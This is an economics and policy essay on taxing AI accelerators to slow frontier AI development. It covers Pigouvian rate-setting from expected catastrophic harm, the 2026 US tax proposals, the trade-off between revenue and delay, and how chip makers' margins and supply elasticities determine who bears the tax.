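# Chip taxes as a way to slow frontier AI development

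## What a chip tax is and why it might slow AI

A chip tax is a tax on accelerators, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run advanced artificial intelligence. The maker, seller or importer pays it once for each accelerator. Most people who want to tax AI hope to raise money or protect jobs, but a chip tax could also slow the race among frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable. If chips cost more, companies should buy fewer of them, and the next generation of models should arrive later. That could leave more time to make those models safer.

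### What the chips do

An accelerator is a chip built to multiply and add large grids of numbers, doing thousands of these calculations at once. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs); Google designs its own, the TPU. GPUs were first made to draw computer graphics, but around 2010 to 2012 researchers started using them to train neural networks. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the present era of AI to that change.

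A neural network uses a very long list of numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training means finding good weights. The developer feeds data through the network, measures how far the output is from what it should have been, adjusts every weight slightly, and repeats this a huge number of times. Training a leading model often takes months and requires thousands of accelerators, wired together in one or more data centres. Engineers count the work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and use the word "compute" for computing power in general.

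R&D compute is all the compute a developer uses to make a model. It includes the final training run and the small experiments, comparisons of methods and failed runs that come before it. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. A single answer takes very little compute, but a popular service gives so many answers that inference can fill data centres too.

Developers compete for AI chips because, as Sastry and colleagues note, general performance improves predictably as more compute goes into a model. Data and algorithms matter too, but they are easy to copy, and many firms can use the same algorithm at once, whereas a chip in one company's data centre is unavailable for use in another's. The supply of chips is slow to expand, and developers must choose between using them to train the next model and using them to earn money from the current one.

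### Pricing a harm

The economic argument for such a tax starts from the idea of an externality, a cost that an activity puts on people who have no say in it and are not compensated. Traffic is a familiar example. Someone who drives into a crowded city centre pays for fuel and loses some time, but also delays everyone behind them. Suppose the trip is worth £6 to the driver after those private costs, and the delay costs other people £10 in total. The driver goes, and the city is £4 worse off. With a congestion charge of £10, this driver takes the bus. Another driver whose trip is worth £15 pays the charge and drives, which is also the right outcome because the trip is worth more than the £10 it costs other people.

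A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, is a charge equal to the external cost of one more unit. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) trace the idea to Pigou's 1920 work, which used factory smoke as an example, and they include catastrophic risk in their review of harms that might count as externalities of AI. The reasoning applies fairly directly to frontier AI, because a developer that advances the frontier keeps the profits while the public bears much of the risk that a poorly understood system causes large-scale damage.

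A tax fits chips less well than it fits cars, though, because owning an accelerator harms nobody. The tax treats chips as a proxy for risk, so a chip that forecasts the weather is taxed as much as one that trains a frontier model. Faivre and Cen warn that a poor proxy taxes some harmful activity too little and some useful activity too much. A flat charge per chip is also the same whether a company is the first to reach a new level of capability or follows others there. *Data Taxation*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, would tax training data to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence and so reduce existential risk. A reader's comment on it pointed out that the first company to reach a new level adds more risk than those that follow, whereas a thousand motorists do about a thousand times the harm of one.

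### Chip taxes and their neighbours

Several different taxes go by the name of "AI tax", and they touch a frontier developer at different points.

| Tax | What it falls on | Does a frontier training run bear it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip tax | Each accelerator, once, at manufacture, sale or import | Yes, through the price of the chips, as does every other use of them |
| Compute tax | Computing done, as the chips run | Yes, and the law could single out training |
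| Token tax | AI output sold to users | No, only sales of the finished model |
| Chip tariff | Accelerators that enter the country | Yes, if the data centre is at home and the chips come from abroad |
| Windfall profits tax | Profits above a normal return | No |

A token is a small piece of text, such as a word or part of one, that a language model reads or produces. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) define token taxes in *Position* as surcharges on inference at the point of sale. A developer that trains a model and keeps it in-house would owe nothing under such a tax, but the tax could still slow research indirectly by cutting the income that funds it.

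The terminology is not settled. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, use "compute tax" for levies on AI hardware as well as on computation. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, distinguishes a tax on the stock of chips and data centres from a tax on the flow of their output, and considers the former the more common proposal. Under Albrecht's distinction, a chip tax is a tax on additions to the stock.

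In practice, a tariff comes closest to a chip tax because the United States imports most of its accelerators. The industry association CCIA estimated that a semiconductor tariff would add $351 billion to data centre costs over five years, assuming chip makers pass on nearly all of the tariff. But tariffs usually aim to bring manufacturing home. If that succeeds, buyers can get domestically made chips without paying the tariff, so it would no longer limit how many they buy.

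### Why chips are practical to tax

Accelerators are easier to tax than much else in AI because they are easier to count. They are physical objects with serial numbers, and a large cluster of them is hard to hide because it draws so much power. Tokens are harder to count. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a policy institute, asks how a tax authority could identify one token when digital things can be divided and rearranged without limit.

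AI chips also come from very few firms. Nvidia designs most of the accelerators on the market, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines TSMC needs to produce them. Sastry and colleagues call this supply chain "extremely concentrated" and give that as one reason why compute is a good point of intervention, along with the ease of detecting it, measuring it and denying it to a user. They list changing the overall pace of AI progress as a possible use of such intervention, but stress that they disagree among themselves about which uses are desirable. A tax authority could collect a chip tax from a handful of companies at the factory gate or the border. The United States already takes a 15 per cent fee on sales of certain AI chips to China, and *Why we should tax AI*, in IPS Journal, gives this as an example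 of how a tax on AI's inputs might work.

Albrecht objects that nobody can define what is being taxed. A GPU can train a language model or render a video game, and a phone that corrects spelling is also computing. This is a serious problem for a tax on computing done, but less so for a tax on chips, because a law can name data-centre accelerators above a performance threshold, much as export controls do, and exempt phones and games consoles. Firms would then have a reason to design chips just below the threshold, so the definition would need regular revision.

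A chip tax also has a procedural advantage in the United States. Faivre and Cen point out that tax bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other AI regulation would need enough votes to overcome a filibuster.

### The chain from tax to safety

A chip tax is meant to reduce risk by slowing AI development. Its rate is based on an estimate of the expected harm from faster development. The tax raises the price developers pay for accelerators, so they buy fewer and finish the next frontier models later. Developers, researchers and governments then use the added time to reduce the danger, for instance by testing models better, finding more reliable ways to control them, or writing rules.

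Any of these steps can fail. The harm may be so uncertain that the tax rate is little better than a guess. A chip maker with a large profit margin may absorb part of the tax, so the buyer's price barely rises. Developers may pay the higher price and buy nearly as many chips. One standard argument against corrective taxes, which Faivre and Cen list, is that firms can treat them as a fee and carry on. A developer with fewer chips may keep its research at full speed by taking chips from inference, or it may find algorithms that get more out of each chip. Even if the tax causes a delay, the world may be no better prepared for the same models if nobody uses the time for safety work or an untaxed rival catches up.

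The effects multiply along the chain, so a single step close to zero brings the whole close to zero, however well the others work.

### The debate of 2026

Proposals to tax AI moved from academic discussion to Congress within about half a year, and slowing frontier AI development was seldom the reason. In March Andrew Yang, the former US presidential candidate, called on the government to stop taxing labour and tax AI instead. Angelo (2026), in *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it’s time to ‘stop taxing labor’*, reports the reasoning that taxes discourage whatever they fall on, so a country worried about employment should not tax hiring. By May the *Wall Street Journal* was explaining the compute tax to its readers. There Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, called it "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation" (quoted in Cato Institute, 2026).

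Johnson wants to slow automation, which would not necessarily slow frontier AI development. Automation depends on how fast businesses put existing models to work, which takes inference compute, while frontier development depends on R&D compute. A tax on tokens sold to employers could therefore slow automation and barely affect the frontier.

The proposals in Congress were mostly about workers and money. Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted a tax on the energy that data centres use, which she presents as a way to invest in people (Warren, 2026, *Why We Need to Tax AI*). Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give the public shares in them. A House bill from Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee would tax either the value of tokens or the revenue from AI services, whichever brings in more. The starting rates would be 2 and 3 per cent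 while unemployment is at or below 5 per cent, and they would rise as unemployment rises (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Because the rates are tied to unemployment, they would stay the same if AI became far more dangerous without putting anyone out of work.

By October, Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator had listed 34 options for taxing AI. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) has two entries on chip taxes, a tax on computer equipment and a chip tariff or export fee, and puts the token tax in a separate group. The aims in its summary are to make companies pay their fair share, make data centres bear the costs they put on their neighbours, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and check power. Discouraging speculative investment is the closest of these to slowing AI development, but the concern behind it is financial. Ramzanali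 also cites polling in which 64 per cent of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and large technology companies. This suggests a tax could be popular, but it doesn't show that voters want one in order to slow AI development.

Opponents often described the slowing effect more plainly than supporters did. In Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), Senator Mike Rounds objects that a tax would slow AI and send it elsewhere. Korinek and Lockwood, writing for the Brookings Institution, compare a tax on compute to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution", since it would hold back the investment that drives productivity growth. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) reports that some prominent backers do want to slow AI development, to give policymakers and workers time to adjust, but argues that the tax would also hurt drug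 development and fraud detection. Those harms are real, but anyone who thinks frontier AI is advancing dangerously fast will see slower investment as the purpose of the tax. Albrecht partly concedes this, saying the tax may be sensible for people who simply want less AI.

Calls to slow frontier AI development for safety came largely from inside the industry. More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking for the means to pace development deliberately (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a slowdown, which President Trump dismissed as a conspiracy that helps China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*).

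### Revenue against delay

In August, Gordon and Patel argued in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, written for the Tax Policy Center in Washington, that two goals for a tax, slowing AI and raising revenue, "pull in opposite directions". A tax that sharply reduces the use of AI shrinks its own base, so one that raises a lot of money probably does so because people keep buying.

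Suppose, for illustration, that buyers take a million accelerators a year at $30,000 each, makers never change their own price, and every 10 per cent of tax cuts sales by 50,000 chips. A 10 per cent tax then raises $2.85 billion and cuts sales by 5 per cent. A 100 per cent tax raises $15 billion and halves sales. At 150 per cent, sales fall by three quarters and revenue drops to about $11 billion. Raising the rate therefore increases both revenue and delay up to 100 per cent, after which further delay reduces revenue. At any given rate, however, the less the tax reduces sales, the more revenue it raises and the less delay it causes. If buyers were so determined that the 100 per cent tax cut sales by only a tenth, it would raise $27 billion but cause little delay.

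In *Tax AI, Create Jobs*, Casar wants an AI tax "both to slow down job loss and to fund a jobs program". A programme funded by the tax needs the taxed activity to continue, so people who depend on the programme would have reason to resist a rate high enough to stop much of that activity.

Raising revenue and slowing AI call for different taxes. Korinek told the *Wall Street Journal* that a compute tax would raise only a little money, which matters much more if the tax is meant to fund a universal basic income than if it is meant to delay AI. For raising revenue, Gordon and Patel see an advantage in taxing true windfall profits, though these are hard to capture, because such a tax leaves the underlying investment intact. By contrast, a tax meant to slow frontier AI has to reduce that investment.

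## Setting the rate by the expected harm

The right rate for a Pigouvian chip tax depends on the expected harm from one more chip. The expected harm from a catastrophe is its probability multiplied by the loss if it happens. Let C be the amount of compute, p(C) the probability of catastrophe at that amount, and L the loss. One more unit of compute adds p′(C) × L to the expected harm, where p′(C) is how much the probability rises per unit. That product is the tax in dollars, and dividing it by the price of the unit gives a percentage rate.

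Strictly, L should exclude whatever part of the loss buyers already take into account, since the owners and staff of AI companies would also die in a catastrophe. But they are such a small share of the population that excluding it barely changes the result.

### A worked example

The example needs a value for a human life. The Stanford economist Jones (2025) writes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that US agencies use about $10 million or more when they set safety rules. Economists call this the value of a statistical life, which reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

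At $10 million per life, a catastrophe that killed everyone in the United States, roughly 330 million people, would cost $3,300 trillion. If one year's build-out of AI data centres raises the probability of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss is $3.3 trillion. If companies spend about $1 trillion on the build-out, each dollar causes $3.30 of expected harm on average, which gives a tax rate of 330 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and the rise in risk is assumed. The table shows how the rate changes under different assumptions about that rise.

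| Rise in risk from one year's build-out | Expected loss | Average rate | Price of a $30,000 accelerator with the tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 percentage points | $330 billion | 33% | $39,900 |
| 0.1 percentage points | $3.3 trillion | 330% | $129,000 |
| 1 percentage point | $33 trillion | 3,300% | $1,020,000 |

Other choices also change the rate, though less. Capital spending includes buildings and power equipment, so if accelerators made up 60 per cent of it, a tax on accelerators alone would have to be 550 per cent to match the same harm. Counting all 8 billion people at the same value per life would multiply every rate by about 24. Growth in spending would lower the rate. Wachter quotes a forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that the industry will spend "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029" on infrastructure. At $3 trillion, a rise of 0.1 points would justify only 110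 per cent, although a build-out three times as large would presumably add more risk.

### The last chip and the average chip

The rates in the table are based on average harm, but a Pigouvian tax should equal the marginal harm, which is the harm from the last unit bought. The two can differ widely. Suppose the build-out adds 0.1 points of risk in total, but the last $100 billion of it adds only 0.002 points, because most of the danger came from the chips that trained the leading model. The marginal harm is then $66 billion on $100 billion of spending, and the right rate is 66 per cent. But if that last $100 billion takes a developer past a dangerous level of capability, and so accounts for half of the added risk, the right rate is 1,650 per cent. A sudden jump in danger at one level of capability also strengthens the case for limiting the quantity of compute directly instead of taxing it.

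The right tax rate also depends on whether the risk comes from the total amount of compute or from how fast that amount grows. If it comes from the total, for instance because more chips let more people run a dangerous model, then every chip adds risk for as long as it runs. In that case a tax helps by reducing the number of chips, but if developers eventually buy the same number anyway, it only postpones the harm.

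If the risk comes from the pace of development, because capability grows faster than people learn to control it, then reaching the same number of chips two years later is safer. Suppose the next generation of models carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, and each extra year of preparation would remove a tenth of that risk. A month's delay then lowers the risk by about 0.04 percentage points, which is worth roughly $1.4 trillion for the US population. The right tax on a chip would be $1.4 trillion multiplied by the fraction of a month by which that chip brings the models forward.

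A chip tax suits the pace account better, since it falls only on new chips. The fit is imperfect because buyers would also pay the tax on chips that merely replace worn-out ones.

### What a legislator can do with the spread

The rates in the table range from 33 per cent, which would resemble a stiff tariff, to 3,300 per cent, which would come close to a ban on AI chips. Legislators could not determine the right rate from the economics or by experiment.

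The calculation is more useful in reverse, starting from a proposed rate and finding the added risk that would justify it. A 10 per cent tax on $1 trillion of spending charges $100 billion, which equals the expected harm if the spending raises the risk of a $3,300 trillion loss by about 3 in 100,000. A 50 per cent tax corresponds to a rise of about 15 in 100,000. A legislator who thinks a year's build-out adds 0.1 percentage points of risk but votes for a 10 per cent tax is charging about a thirtieth of the expected harm. Anyone who opposes even a 10 per cent tax must believe that the added risk is below 3 in 100,000, that fewer chips wouldn't reduce it, or that AI's benefits to the public are large enough to offset it.

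High rates are also harder to set correctly. The right rate equals the harm from the last chip companies buy with the tax in place, and a tax of several hundred per cent would probably reduce purchases a lot. The harm from the last chip in a much smaller build-out could be quite different from any earlier estimate. This is a reason to start with a moderate rate and revise it, provided the moderate rate is high enough to have any effect.

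### What economists have estimated

In *How Much Should We Spend*, Jones considers how much a society should pay for work that makes AI safer, but does not calculate a tax rate. The basic calculation is close to the one above. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. This is more than a year of US output per head, which is about $85,000, but people could spread the payment over 10 or 20 years, and it would protect several decades of remaining life. Jones also compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

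Jones then builds a model in which people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. In the baseline case, AI carries a one-time 1 per cent risk of extinction in ten years' time. Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best choice is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

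The model's results are hard to reconcile with its starting value of $10 million per life. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person at today's income, but removing a third of a percentage point of risk is worth only about $33,000 per person at that value. The gap may come from how the model converts a ten-year period into yearly spending. The simple $100,000 calculation seems a safer guide than the figures of 15.8 or 8.1 per cent.

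Jones's more cautious figure for safety spending is at least 1 per cent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, as Gilson (2026) reports for Stanford's business school. In slides for a talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls $100 billion a year easy to justify and asks whether to tax GPUs and spend the revenue on safety. If AI investment stayed at $1 trillion despite the tax, raising those sums would take rates of about 31 and 10 per cent. The 31 per cent is close to the lowest rate in the table only by coincidence, since it is the rate needed to fund a safety budget, while the table's rate is based on the price of a harm.

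The case for setting the rate by the expected harm does not depend on caring about distant generations. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

Surveys of experts give much higher probabilities than 0.1 per cent. Jones cites one, published in 2024, in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded, and the means were above 10 per cent. The survey predates the models of 2025 and 2026, so these researchers might answer differently now.

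Such a number cannot go straight into the formula, because the surveys measure how likely respondents think a catastrophe is, while the tax depends on how much that likelihood changes with compute. A researcher who puts the risk at 1 per cent but thinks a three-year delay would halve it has given a strong reason for a chip tax, while one who puts it at 10 per cent but thinks the delay would not change it has given none. If a 5 per cent risk accumulated evenly over ten years of build-out, each year would add 0.5 percentage points and the average rate would be 1,650 per cent, but the surveys do not support the assumption that it does.

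Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, derive a tax from a model in which each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that grows faster but may turn out to be harmful. They start with a 20 per cent chance of an eventual disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology could not then switch back, and the damage in each of those would be one to five times its output. Waiting is valuable because each year without a disaster makes one less likely. With these numbers, the best path reaches full adoption in about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year, and in almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 per cent. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because the damage grows along with the technology.

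Their tax on each sector is the expected damage to society minus the part that firms bear themselves. Suppose a disaster would cause damage of four times a sector's output every year from then on, and firms would bear half of it. The damage they don't bear is then twice the sector's output each year. The chance of a disaster in the first year is 20 per cent times 5 per cent, or 1 per cent, and the chance that the sector is also stuck with the technology is 0.5 per cent. To get the present value of the expected damage, they multiply the damage firms don't bear by that 0.5 per cent, then divide by the discount rate of 4 per cent minus the technology's growth rate. The tax comes to about 71 per cent of the sector's output if the technology grows at 2.6 per cent, and 500 per cent, or seven times as much, if it grows at 3.8 per cent, with the same chance of disaster.

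The tax also rises as the technology becomes more capable and falls as years pass without a disaster. It eventually falls to zero only if people learn about the danger faster than the technology grows. A chip tax designed this way would need regular revision, and a year without a disaster would not always justify a cut.

The model fits frontier AI only loosely. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the timing of the disaster doesn't depend on how many sectors adopt the technology, so slower adoption limits the damage without making the disaster less likely. People who want to slow frontier development usually worry that development itself could cause the disaster. The model supports caution about irreversible steps, but its numbers don't apply to chips.

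### Harm does not follow the number of chips

Chips are a poor proxy for risk if the first developer to reach a new capability causes most of the danger and data centres running older models cause almost none. The following made-up breakdown of the $1 trillion build-out shows how much a uniform rate could differ from the expected harm in that case. It keeps the total rise in risk at 0.1 points.

| Buyer | Spending | Added risk | Expected harm | Tax at 330%, if spending stays the same |
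| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading developer | $100 billion | 0.08 points | $2,640 billion | $330 billion |
| Second developer | $100 billion | 0.015 points | $495 billion | $330 billion |
| Third developer | $100 billion | 0.005 points | $165 billion | $330 billion |
| Everyone else | $700 billion | none | none | $2,310 billion |

The leading developer pays tax equal to an eighth of the harm it causes, while buyers who cause no harm pay 70 per cent of the tax. To make the leading developer pay for all of its harm, the rate would have to rise to 2,640 per cent for every buyer, including hospitals and weather services. Taxing chips by use, instead of taxing each chip, could narrow the gap between what buyers pay and the harm they cause.

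How much this matters depends on how a catastrophe would happen. If the danger is that a new capability spreads irreversibly once it is shown to be possible, the first developer does most of the harm, and a copy made six months later adds little. If the danger is that a developer loses control of its own system, the follower adds almost as much risk as the leader. For example, if each developer with a sufficiently capable model has an independent 1 per cent chance of losing control, one such developer creates a risk of 1 per cent and two create a risk of 1.99 per cent.

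A close race also makes it harder to say what the leader is responsible for. If the second developer is only a month behind, the leader has brought the danger forward by just one month. Any developer can reason this way, and Jones describes the result to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab keeps racing because it expects the others to carry on whatever it does. A uniform tax has an advantage here because it raises costs for the leader and its followers together. The rate should depend on how much safer the world would be if all of them slowed down, which can be a great deal even when one lab slowing down alone would achieve almost nothing.

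A crude tax can also be better than no tax. A 10 per cent tax prevents only purchases that are worth less than 10 per cent more than their price to the buyer, so buyers lose about 5 cents on average for each dollar they no longer spend. The tax does more good than harm if each of those dollars would have caused more than 5 cents of expected harm to other people. Even in the top row of the first table, which assumes the smallest rise in risk, the average harm is 33 cents per dollar. Acemoglu and Lensman similarly find that a single tax rate for all sectors can improve on no regulation, but cannot generally bring about the best outcome because it does not change the order in which sectors adopt the technology. They find that combining it with a temporary ban on the most dangerous uses works better than either policy alone.

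But the 5-cent test applies to the purchases the tax prevents, which may not be average ones. If universities and small firms cancel their orders while frontier developers pay the tax and keep buying, the tax could prevent almost no harm. The argument for a crude tax therefore holds only if frontier developers cut back too. I think this condition matters more than the exact rate.

### The benefits lost by waiting

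Slowing AI also delays its benefits, and the tax rate should be lowered to account for those that go to people other than the buyers of chips, such as medical advances whose value the developer cannot capture. The profits and savings that buyers expect should not be subtracted, because buyers already weigh them when they decide whether a chip is worth its price. Suppose a year's build-out saves 100,000 American lives through such advances. At $10 million each, that is worth $1 trillion, or 100 per cent of the spending. Subtracting it lowers the 330 per cent rate to 230 per cent and turns the 33 per cent rate into a subsidy of 67 per cent. At the low end of the risk estimates, it is therefore uncertain whether chips should be taxed or subsidized.

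Longer lives matter much more than extra income in deciding how much AI risk to accept, because extra years of life do not lose their value in the way that extra income does. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction for each year of use. If people value extra income highly even when they are already rich, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If extra income soon loses its value, the best choice is to stop after 4.5 years, accepting a 4 per cent risk, or never to start if the yearly risk is 2 per cent. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research reports that if AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 4 per cent to 25 per cent or more.

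These results assume that the economy would not grow without AI. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* to include growth from other sources and finds a weaker case for accepting high risks, because people still get richer while they wait.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues for speed based on the lives it could save. About 170,000 people die every day, and an AI far more capable than humans might cure ageing. Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if the technology worked. Under these assumptions, launching the AI raises life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching, but a chip tax would only delay the launch. When Bostrom assumes that safety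 improves with time, waiting is often worthwhile, usually for less than ten years.

In the earlier example, a month's delay lowers the risk by 0.04 percentage points, which saves about 3.3 million lives in expectation across the world's 8 billion people. About 5.1 million people die in a month. If advanced AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, the delay loses about 2.6 million lives and is worth it. If AI would prevent two thirds, the delay loses slightly more lives than it saves. Ordinary medical progress would prevent some of these deaths anyway, which favours waiting. So does the argument in Jones's working paper *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that the benefits of AI may come slowly, because the tasks it cannot yet do limit the gains from those it can, while a single attack on a weak point could do great damage quickly.

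Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, though in a LessWrong discussion of the paper he declines to endorse that standpoint all things considered. Giving weight to future generations would strengthen the case for delay, since extinction would prevent them from ever existing. In Bostrom's analysis, the best course under many assumptions is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, when safety researchers can study the system itself. A chip tax puts the delay too early, because it slows development of the capability. Once a developer has the finished model, it has already paid the tax on its chips, so the tax gives it no reason to wait.

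## How chip buyers and chip makers respond to a tax

The same tax rate can cut chip sales by a lot or hardly at all, depending on how buyers and makers respond to price changes. Economists measure these responses as elasticities. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases fall when the buyer's price rises by 1 per cent. If it is 0.5, a 10 per cent price rise cuts purchases by about 5 per cent. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which output falls when the price makers receive falls by 1 per cent. Demand or supply is called inelastic if its elasticity is below one and elastic if it is above one.

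### From two elasticities to one

A tax separates the price the buyer pays from the price the maker keeps. If the maker keeps P and the tax rate is t, the buyer pays P(1+t). Suppose both elasticities stay the same at every price, and call them εd for demand and εs for supply. Then

chips buyers want = A × [P(1+t)]^(−εd)

chips makers offer = B × P^(εs)

where A and B are constants that set the size of the market. The market settles at the price where the two amounts are equal. Solving for P shows that the tax multiplies the maker's price by (1+t)^(−εd/(εd+εs)). Putting that price back into the supply equation gives the change in quantity:

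chips sold with the tax ÷ chips sold without it = (1+t)^(−εd·εs/(εd+εs))

The effective elasticity, εd·εs/(εd+εs), is roughly the percentage by which chip sales fall for each 1 per cent of tax. With a demand elasticity of 0.5 and a supply elasticity of 0.1, it is 0.05 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.08. If the supply elasticity is 2 instead, it is 1 ÷ 2.5, or 0.4. The table shows the effect of several tax rates in both cases.

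| Tax rate | Chips lost, supply elasticity 0.1 | Rise in buyer's price | Chips lost, supply elasticity 2 | Rise in buyer's price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| 50% | 3.3% | 7.0% | 15% | 38% |
| 100% | 5.6% | 12% | 24% | 74% |
| 330% | 11% | 28% | 44% | 221% |

Suppose an accelerator sells for $30,000 before a 50 per cent tax is introduced. If supply responds little to price, the maker cuts its pre-tax price to about $21,400 and the buyer pays $32,100 including tax. If supply responds strongly to price, the maker still receives about $27,700 and the buyer pays $41,500.

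The effective elasticity is always lower than both the supply elasticity and the demand elasticity. With a supply elasticity of 0.1, it stays below 0.1 even if buyers are extremely sensitive to price. So while supply is this rigid, it hardly matters whether AI companies would pay almost anything for chips.

### Where the tax goes when supply is tight

Supply is tight at several points. ASML's most advanced lithography machines depend on mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects ASML to make about 100 of these machines a year by 2030 (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, August 2026). In the same interview, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, estimates that investing $6 billion in chip factories is enough to produce another gigawatt of AI compute every year. Each gigawatt can earn many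 times that sum, so the incentive to expand is very strong. But Dylan Patel thinks companies far up the supply chain react slowly, and he doubts there will be a large extra expansion within the next three years.

Memory is the other main bottleneck. Accelerators need large amounts of very fast memory, and TrendForce expects the shortage to last through 2028. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, expects demand for its products to exceed supply at least until early 2028, according to Manufacturing Dive.

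These bottlenecks stop makers from producing more chips, but judging a tax requires knowing whether they would produce fewer. Their supply contracts make a quick cut unlikely. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts Nvidia's commitments to suppliers at $390 billion, and Kress says the supply agreements run to the end of the decade, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). A company that has promised to buy that much memory and factory capacity has good reason to keep turning it into chips.

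A chip maker with high margins can absorb a large tax without selling fewer chips. Suppose a maker can produce a million accelerators a year at a cost of $7,500 each, and buyers will take exactly a million at $30,000. If the maker kept its price at $30,000 under a 50 per cent tax, buyers would pay $45,000 and some chips would go unsold. If it cut its price to $20,000, buyers would still pay $30,000, and the maker would sell all million chips at a profit of $12,500 each. It could offset higher taxes in the same way up to 300 per cent, when the price it receives would fall to its cost of $7,500.

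A seller with gross margin m, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of making the product, can absorb a tax of up to m/(1−m). Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 per cent for the quarter that ended in October 2026, which gives a limit of just under 300 per cent. But gross margin leaves out research and other overheads, which a company must also cover if it wants to design the next chip. After those costs, Nvidia's operating income was $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, which gives a limit of about 200 per cent.

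Higher memory prices are reducing this cushion. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* reports that Nvidia forecasts a gross margin of 71.5 per cent for the quarter ending in January and 72.5 per cent for fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. A margin of 71.5 per cent puts the limit at about 250 per cent. But much of the lost margin has gone to the memory makers. Micron, one of the three big ones, forecasts a gross margin of about 81 per cent for a single quarter, according to Futu. Once current contracts end, a tax could also come partly out of the memory makers' profits.

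Nvidia also seems to charge less than buyers would pay. It told investors that supply limited its forecast of 70 per cent growth, so some buyers presumably wanted chips at the going price and could not get them. In that case, Nvidia could add some of the tax to its price, and waiting customers would replace those who left. Buyers would pay more, but the number of chips sold would stay the same.

While the shortage lasts, even a fairly high chip tax would work largely as a tax on scarcity profits. Nvidia's data-centre sales are running at about $430 billion a year. If Nvidia absorbed a 50 per cent tax in full, the government would collect about $143 billion a year and slow frontier developers very little.

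The effect of a tax should grow with time, because makers decide years ahead whether to build new factories and will build fewer if they expect a tax to take much of the profit. The two supply elasticities in the table, which are illustrative rather than measured, can represent the periods before and after those factories would have opened. A 50 per cent tax might remove 3 per cent of chips in the first period and 15 per cent in the second. These figures assume that makers cannot avoid the tax by selling elsewhere. If only one country taxes chips, makers can ship them abroad instead of cutting their price, so supply to that country is much more elastic.

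### Scarcity or market power

The formula assumes that makers take the market price as given, but Nvidia is large enough to set its own price. This matters most when there is no shortage. A dominant seller with spare capacity may also have a 75 per cent margin, because it deliberately keeps its price high, but it will not necessarily absorb a tax.

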